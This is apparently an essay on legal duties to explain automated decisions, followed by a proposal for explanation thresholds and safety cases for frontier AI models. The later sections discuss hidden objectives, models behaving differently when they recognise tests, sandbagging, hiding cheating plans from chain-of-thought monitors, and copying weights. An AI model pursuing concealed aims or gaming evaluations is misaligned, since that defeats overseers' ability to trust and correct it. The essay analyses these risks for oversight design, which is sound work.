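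The Act does not treat systems that only do preparatory work as high-risk, unless they profile people. A drafting tool that judges Marie's reliability from her record probably profiles her, which would rule out the exception even if the supplier argued that drafting is only preparatory work.

Article 86 is the easiest of these rules for Marie's letter to satisfy. The office could add that a language model drafted the letter and an official approved it, then point to the savings limit and the weak evidence. She could reply that the missed appointment was also a main element, but she would first have to find out about it.

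### Where the open-source exemption stops

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models themselves, and it places fewer duties on developers who release them openly. If a model has a free and open-source licence and its developer publishes the weights and information about its architecture and use, the developer does not have to keep technical documentation for regulators or prepare information for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

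The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations. It also does not exempt high-risk uses, so a supplier that builds Marie's benefits system on an open model still owes the office everything that Article 13 requires.

Critics can fairly say that this exemption substitutes openness for scrutiny. Open developers do not have to document how they trained and tested the model or where the data came from, and nobody can learn these things from the weights. The supplier of the benefits system would then have to describe the model's limits, even though the developer had no duty to explain those limits to the supplier.

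One argument for the exemption is that small laboratories and universities might stop publishing models if they had to do the paperwork of a large company. Another is that the supplier can test and retrain an open-weight model in ways that customers of a closed one cannot. This second argument is reasonable for a supplier with the skill to run its own tests. But publication does not oblige anyone to test the model, and the experience with OpenSSL suggests that everyone may assume somebody else has tested it.

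The exemption also does little to reward the developers who publish most. Zingg and colleagues note that the legal risk of publishing training data may grow if an influential user, such as a government, draws attention to the model. A developer that publishes only a summary of its data avoids much of that risk and gets the same exemption. Requiring developers to publish their training data as well would fit the case for openness better, though far fewer models would qualify.

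### Explanations in the cockpit

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, for example in a cockpit or an air traffic control centre. The guidance is not yet binding law, but in November 2025 EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

Under the guidance, a company that wants approval lists everyone who needs an explanation and what they need it for. Engineers, certification staff and accident investigators need enough information, including recorded data, to find out why the system behaved as it did. Pilots and controllers need an explanation that suits their task, their expertise and the time they have. A pilot with seconds to avoid another aircraft might need only the other aircraft's position and the system's confidence level, while an investigator can spend months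 on the same event.

The company also has to show that the explanations are valid, not just readable. The guidance covers systems that learn before approval and then stay fixed, so, like the French decision, it does not allow for a system that rewrites its rules while in use.

Benefits offices could borrow this method. They would have to decide what Marie, the official and an auditor each need, and, before sending any of the model's letters, test whether the letters give the real reasons. A model that often left out what had influenced it would fail this test.

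### What the rules have in common

| Rule | Who explains what to whom | Level of detail | Who checks | If the explanation is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **French decision of 2018** | A public body tells the person how the algorithm handled her case | "In detail", but intelligible | The administration on appeal, then the courts | The algorithm cannot be the sole basis of the decision |
| **American credit law** | A lender tells the applicant the principal reasons for a refusal | A few specific factors, without saying how they counted | Federal agencies and the courts | The lender has broken the law and risks enforcement or a lawsuit |
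| **GDPR, after C-203/22** | An organisation tells the person which procedure and principles it applied to her data | Concise; a counterfactual may do | Data protection authorities and the courts | An order to disclose, or a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's turnover |
| **AI Act, Article 13** | A provider tells the organisation using the system how to interpret its output | Instructions that cover accuracy, risks and oversight | Market surveillance authorities | Fines, or removal of the system from the market |
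| **AI Act, Article 86** | The organisation tells the person what role the system played and the main elements of the decision | "Clear and meaningful" | National authorities and the courts | Penalties that national law sets |
| **EASA guidance** | A developer provides for engineers, investigators and crews | Depends on the task, expertise and time available | EASA | The system may not get approval |

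All these rules regulate how a system is used. The same language model could be lawful for summarising a French ministry's press coverage and unlawful as the only decision-maker on housing benefit. A developer therefore cannot make its model "explainable enough" for the law in general, and each organisation that uses the model has to consider its own purpose.

These laws also ask for less than a full account of a model's mechanism. The French rule comes closest, but the detail it demands concerns only one person's case. This makes the rules easier to meet, because an explanation that only has to hold for a limited range of cases can be much simpler than one of the whole model, as Rao proves.

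Most of these laws share a weakness, which is that they depend on someone noticing a false explanation. Marie can check whether her letter states the savings limit correctly, but she cannot tell that a missed appointment counted against her. If it had a reason to look, an authority with access to the model and the file could find out.

### Whether the letter's reasons should count

Judges have long distrusted explanations that officials produce only after someone complains. In his lecture *AI and Public Law* (2025), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, discussed how this applies to automated decisions. He said that British public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, though a statute or the demands of fairness can create one. A body that had to give reasons when it made its decision cannot ordinarily change or add to them later, particularly without a record from the time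 to support the new version.

Recording reasons early is a useful safeguard with people, because an official who writes them down before anyone objects has less cause to invent them. It doesn't help much with a language model, which can write a false rationale in the same second as the decision, so Marie's letter would look like a proper record made at the time.

Sales thinks courts should be somewhat more willing to accept reasons given after an automated decision, since it may be hard for the system to produce them at the time. But he wants judges to be careful when the responsible official cannot explain the system's decision. He also suggests that automated help is lawful only if the official exercises real oversight, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and considers all the relevant data.

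This suggests that the office owes Marie the reasons on which it acted, which need not be the model's. If an official reads her bank statements and her mother's letter and decides for himself that the evidence is weak, the reason in the office's letter to Marie is true. The model's role is then like that of a junior clerk whose draft a superior checked and adopted. Similarly, under the American commentary, the reasons for a decision that a person makes by judgment must relate to what that person actually reviewed.

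If the official only signs the letter, the office has acted on the model's output without anyone knowing whether the letter is true. An official who approves 200 letters in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. That might be enough to compare a bank balance with a limit, but not to decide whether to believe someone about her mother's money. Written reasons that an official has only signed should not satisfy any of these rules, however well they read.

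Even a careful official can miss a pattern of discrimination. Suppose the model searches for problems more thoroughly in the files of claimants with foreign names. Each refusal it drafts might cite a real breach of the rules, which the official confirms, but other claimants with the same breach would still be paid. The office would discover the discrimination only by comparing how the model treated many similar files.

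## Designing an explanation test for frontier models

The laws that require explanations concern decisions about individual people, such as the one about Marie's housing benefit. A company about to release a general-purpose model has no such decision to explain. Its customers may use the model to draft letters or run software projects unattended for days, and the company cannot list every use in advance. An explanation test for the model would have to cover its general tendencies, especially those that ordinary testing could miss.

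### The parts of a threshold

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding of something, in a given context and for a given goal. The definition rightly includes an audience and a purpose. But almost any true statement about a model contributes a little to somebody's understanding, so no developer could fail a test based on this definition. The paper also cites an analysis concluding that the EU AI Act's rules are too abstract to yield specific measures of explainability.

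A test that a developer can fail needs five parts:

| Part | What it settles | A possible version for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | What the developer has to establish | The model has no hidden objective, meaning an aim that it pursues while concealing it |
| **Evidence** | What the developer may rely on | Readings of internal activity that assessors have confirmed by changing that activity, plus training records and behaviour in situations the developer did not choose |
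| **Pass mark** | How good the evidence must be | The same assessors, using the same methods, found the planted objective in all 299 test models |
| **Assessor** | Who judges it | An outside team that the developer cannot dismiss |
| **Consequence** | What happens after a failure | The developer may not release the model or give it access to the company's own systems |

The claim to be tested needs the most care, because nobody can test whether a model is "understood". Apollo Research has more testable claims for its work inside OpenAI, which began with an agreement in November 2026. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess the claims that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that hard testing does not provoke subversion, that models have never attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning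 behind it would be detectable. Any of these could be false, which makes them worth testing. The terms thezvi quotes provide for two public reports, but include no pass mark and no duty to hold back a model if a claim fails.

### Full mechanistic understanding

The most demanding standard would require a complete account of what every part of the network does and how the parts produce each answer. If assessors could follow such an account, they could look for a hidden objective directly. No developer could supply this account today, since even the best traces of short factual answers capture a small fraction of the mechanism.

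Better tools may not be enough. Rao shows that, for functions whose output changes only gradually with their inputs, the complexity of an accurate explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A loan model might have twenty inputs, while a prompt to a language model can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. A particular model may be easier to explain than this general result suggests, but a regulator could not count on that.

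For now, then, the rule would amount to a ban on frontier models. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Legislators who agree with them would do better to pass a ban openly than to call it an explanation test and leave developers to argue about whether their models pass.

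### Predicting what a model will do

In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed *understanding-based evaluations*. Developers would have to show that they understand a model well enough to predict its behaviour in new situations. They would not need to account for every calculation, and they could use whatever methods worked.

An assessor could run such a test like this:

1. The assessor writes a set of situations that the developer has not seen.
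2. The developer predicts what the model will do in each, without running it.
3. The assessor runs the model and scores the predictions.
4. The assessor compares the score with that of someone who has seen only the model's past answers.

The comparison is necessary because people can often predict a system without understanding it. If a model behaves normally in 99 situations out of 100, someone who always predicts normal behaviour will be right 99% of the time but miss the one case that matters.

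The assessor therefore needs situations in which rival explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose a model reliably writes secure code. It may have learned to write secure code in general, or to satisfy a grader that checks for security. Both explanations predict secure code whenever there is a grader, so the assessor should test the model on a task without one. The developer will predict the result if they have correctly identified why the model writes secure code, but may not if they have only watched it pass its tests.

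This is a much more realistic standard, but it covers only situations that an assessor can stage. For example, a model might recognise a staged opportunity to copy its own weights to another computer, and a real one would be too dangerous to offer. In such cases the assessor would have to trust that the explanation holds outside the situations where its predictions have proved correct.

### Explanation inside a safety case

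A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have long used them. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases for AI and says a full one could run to hundreds of pages. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible, but it wants the argument to be checkable and, ideally, to put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

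In a safety case, an explanation is one kind of evidence beside testing and monitoring, and it can be useful even if it is weak. Suppose that testing misses 10% of dangerous models, that monitoring misses 10% of those, and that an examination of the model's internal activity misses half of the remainder. Together they miss

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.5\%.$$

Those figures are invented, and multiplying them assumes that monitoring is no more likely to miss a model that testing missed than any other model. A model that can detect when it is being observed might evade both. If monitoring missed 80% of the models that testing missed, the two together would miss 8%. Examining internal activity, the same weak method as before, would lower that to 4%, removing four percentage points of risk instead of half a point.

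Explanation is therefore most valuable where the other pieces of evidence could all fail for the same reason. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude's good behaviour in some safety tests depended partly on its treating them as tests. They were still far from explaining the model, but they had learned that those tests deserved less weight.

The danger is that a developer that cannot explain anything about its model could hide this in a long argument by adding more test results. To prevent this, a regulator could require the case to include a few specific claims that need evidence from inside the model, and reject the whole case if any of them fails. A good first claim would be that the model's results in safety tests do not depend on its recognising the tests. This seems the best of the three designs, because assessors could apply it before anyone has a full theory of language models, and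 a failed explanation would still have consequences.

### What the laboratories have promised

OpenAI has moved towards safety cases, but mostly for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successes.) OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

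The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not deployment. They recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition that would block progress. This is close to a condition on what happens inside a model, although the article gives no figures for those levels.

By 18 November OpenAI had started using safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI measures monitorability during training and before deployment, but it doesn't appear to have published the minimum level a model must reach. In September it had released GPT-6 Astra after reporting a substantial fall in monitorability.

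OpenAI's older commitments depend on what a model can do and how well the company has contained the risk. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The framework listed sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards only as subjects for further research. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. A developer could satisfy rules like these without knowing how its model works. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* earlier compared three companies and likewise found conditions for halting development if protective measures were inadequate.

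Anthropic has used interpretability in pre-release audits, including those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The methods helped people find and investigate faults, which is different from setting a level of understanding that a model has to reach. OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire, an interpretability company, is similar. Goodfire will examine the internals of OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

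Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well developers can look inside it, and on whether they are willing or required to hold it back. Common Dreams reports that he wants legislation that sets mandatory safety thresholds and lets the government block unsafe models. Its summary of his proposal does not mention a threshold for explanation.

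None of these commitments appears to make explanation a binding condition of release. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, comes closest by proposing industry-wide limits on capability. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether they can reliably monitor the model's behaviour. This requires less than explanation, because a monitor can catch sabotage from a model's actions without anyone knowing why the model attempted it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

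### How much a perfect score proves

Assessors who find no hidden objective in a model may have missed one. The only way to measure how often they miss is to test them on models in which somebody else has planted faults, as researchers did in the 2025 auditing exercise.

If the assessors miss a share $m$ of planted faults, and the test models are independent, their chance of a perfect score on $n$ models is $(1-m)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

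$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With 20 successes out of 20, the bound is 13.9%. Assessors with a perfect record could therefore still be missing about one hidden objective in seven. To bring the bound down to 1%, they need

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

which means 299 successes without a miss.

| Test models, all solved | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Chance of a perfect score if assessors really miss 10% | If they miss 1% | If they miss 0.1% |
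|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 13.9% | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| **59** | 5.0% | 0.2% | 55% | 94% |
| **299** | 1.0% | Almost zero | 5% | 74% |

Even assessors who miss only one fault in a thousand would fail the strict test about a quarter of the time. A regulator could allow one miss, but the assessors would then need 473 test models for the same 1% bound.

Current methods would do badly at any of these levels. The best set of tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments succeeded 58% of the time. If that rate applied to every test model, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be about 1 in 50,000.

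Many test models can also share the same few faults. Those experiments used 56 models but only 14 hidden behaviours. If assessors who can find a behaviour in one model can always find it in the others that have it, 299 models with 14 behaviours amount to 14 independent trials, and a perfect score gives a bound of 19%. The organisers would need to vary the faults as well as the models.

The test would also need to include clean models, because assessors who declare that every model has a hidden objective will never miss one. Even careful assessors can flag harmless models, as happened in the sandbagging exercise. To show that their false-alarm rate is below 1%, assessors would have to judge another 299 clean models without a mistake.

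Even a low miss rate doesn't establish how likely a particular model is to have a hidden objective, because that also depends on how likely it was before the examination. Suppose that chance was 10%. If the assessors miss 14% of such models and never raise false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.5%. With a miss rate of 1%, it falls to about 0.1%. The safety case would need a justification for the initial 10%, and nobody knows how to estimate that figure well.

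### Planted faults and natural ones

These calculations apply to faults like the ones in the test, which may be easier to find than natural faults because narrow fine-tuning can leave traces. A natural fault may also be mixed with useful abilities, or have no simple description. An assessor can be clearly right that a model "favours Russia's interests", but a tendency to cut corners when a task becomes long and frustrating is harder to describe.

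Researchers can also plant only the faults they have thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. The company paused access after staff saw new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment tests had missed. A set of faults planted a month earlier would probably not have included them either.

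As a partial remedy, a developer could keep model versions that had naturally occurring faults and give them to assessors who don't know what the faults were. The early version of Opus 4.6 that answered English messages in Russian would be suitable. However, there won't be 299 good examples for a long time, and they will include only faults that somebody managed to find.

### Passing the test without being safe

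A developer that needs to pass the test could try many explanation methods and submit only one that happened to score well. A method that misses 10% of faults has only a 12% chance of a perfect score on 20 test models, but a developer with ten such methods has about a 73% chance that at least one will get a perfect score, if their results are independent. Assessors should therefore keep the test models secret, replace them often and record every attempt.

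If a company trains a model by rewarding explanations that reviewers find convincing, the model may learn to write convincing explanations whether or not they are true. A reviewer's approval should therefore count as evidence only if the explanation also predicts something the reviewer can check, such as what will happen when someone changes the supposed cause.

Training a model to meet the pass mark can make the evidence less reliable. Suppose a model's chain of thought reveals a plan to cheat, and the developer trains the model until no such plan appears. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may only have stopped writing about it. For this reason, OpenAI's training guidelines recommend that automated graders not see the model's reasoning. This separation is easy to get wrong. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a second-hand post on the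 site Skool, OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that some training runs had accidentally included chains of thought in the reward, but reported no clear sign that the affected models had become harder to monitor.

The same problem could affect readings of internal activity. If a probe shows that a model recognises tests, a developer can train the model until the probe shows nothing, but the model may still recognise tests in a way the probe can't detect. Making twenty versions and releasing the one with the best reading can have the same effect, even without training on the probe. Assessors therefore need some methods that the developer has never used for training or selection. When a reading is bad, the developer should have to find the cause, as Anthropic did with the Russian replies.

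### Where to set the bar

Developers might also favour a bar that their current models already clear. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports scores from March 2026 for how well models can control their chain of thought, where lower is better. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.3%, and most of the other frontier models in the study scored below 10%. A 10% limit set then would have required no change to most of these models.

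But such a limit could have mattered within months. By OpenAI's later measurements, GPT-5.5 would have passed, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would have failed. A lenient limit can preserve a useful property that developers might otherwise lose as they improve their models, but only if they can't raise the limit as soon as a new model exceeds it.

If the bar is set so high that no explanation of the permitted length can be accurate enough, developers cannot meet it however hard they work. They might leave the country or press for exemptions, and an official who has granted one exemption will find the next harder to refuse. A high bar is easier to defend when it restricts only the most dangerous uses.

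### Raising the standard with autonomy and stakes

A graded threshold would do this by requiring more explanation as a model gains freedom to act and people lose the ability to catch or undo its mistakes. It might look like this:

| What the model does | What else limits the harm | Explanation required |
|---|---|---|
| **Drafts text that a person checks in full** | The person can reject the draft | Sources or reasons that the person can verify |
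| **Acts alone inside a sandbox** | It cannot reach outside systems | Evidence that monitors can detect misconduct |
| **Acts alone with customers' files or internet access** | Monitoring, and the ability to reverse some actions | Predictions of its behaviour in new situations, and evidence that its test results do not depend on recognising tests |
| **Runs the developer's own systems or helps to train its successor** | Very little, if it can interfere with the safeguards | Evidence against a hidden objective, from assessors with a very low measured miss rate |

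OpenAI already relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on a model's alignment as the model gains broader access. If a company is going to rely more on a model's intentions, it is reasonable to ask for better evidence about them.

No current method could meet the last requirement, so developers would have to keep people in charge of that work. This would hold back companies that expect AI to speed up their research. But the restriction would be much narrower than a ban, because people could still use the same model for tasks such as drafting letters. Amodei's idea of waiting 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps develop its successors would also put a condition on this use, but without requiring an explanation.

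The regulator also has to decide what moves a model from one level to the next. OpenAI proposes basing its capability limits on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of about 8, and lower is better. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. A model's access would be a simpler trigger, since an auditor can check whether a company has given the model a password or an internet connection. Capability tests would still be needed, because models with the same access can differ in how dangerous they are.

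### When other people can change the model

Both triggers are difficult to use with open weights. The developer cannot know who will connect the model to the internet, and the monitor that justified a pass is present only if the person running the model chooses to run the monitor too.

The result of an explanation test applies only to the weights that were tested. A hospital that downloads the model can check the file's hash to confirm that it has those weights, and then rely on the assessors' findings. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own records, the weights change, and someone has to check whether the new version still has the property that mattered.

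*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts publishing a model's weights as deployment, so a developer could have to make a safety case first. Its definition of a developer excludes companies that build products on someone else's model, although these companies are often the ones that modify a model with open weights. A workable threshold would need to cover both developers and these companies. Before publication, assessors could fine-tune several copies in ordinary ways, for example on legal documents or another language, and repeat their examination on each. If the evidence against a hidden objective disappeared after a day of harmless training, the original pass would be worth little to most users.

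Tse and colleagues exclude loss of control from the risks covered by their framework for open models because they have seen no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They may be right about how likely a model is to have a hidden objective, since that does not depend on who can download it. But nobody can recall an open model if assessors find a hidden objective after release, so its developer should need stronger evidence beforehand than the developer of a closed model.

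After a model is published, an organisation that uses a modified version for serious work should have to meet the threshold for that use. The developer could make this more affordable by publishing its explanation tools and some of the planted test models, and hospitals that use the same version could share results. Open weights also let anyone repeat and challenge the assessors' work.

None of this would stop deliberate misuse, so the decision to publish the weights needs a separate worst-case test, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.
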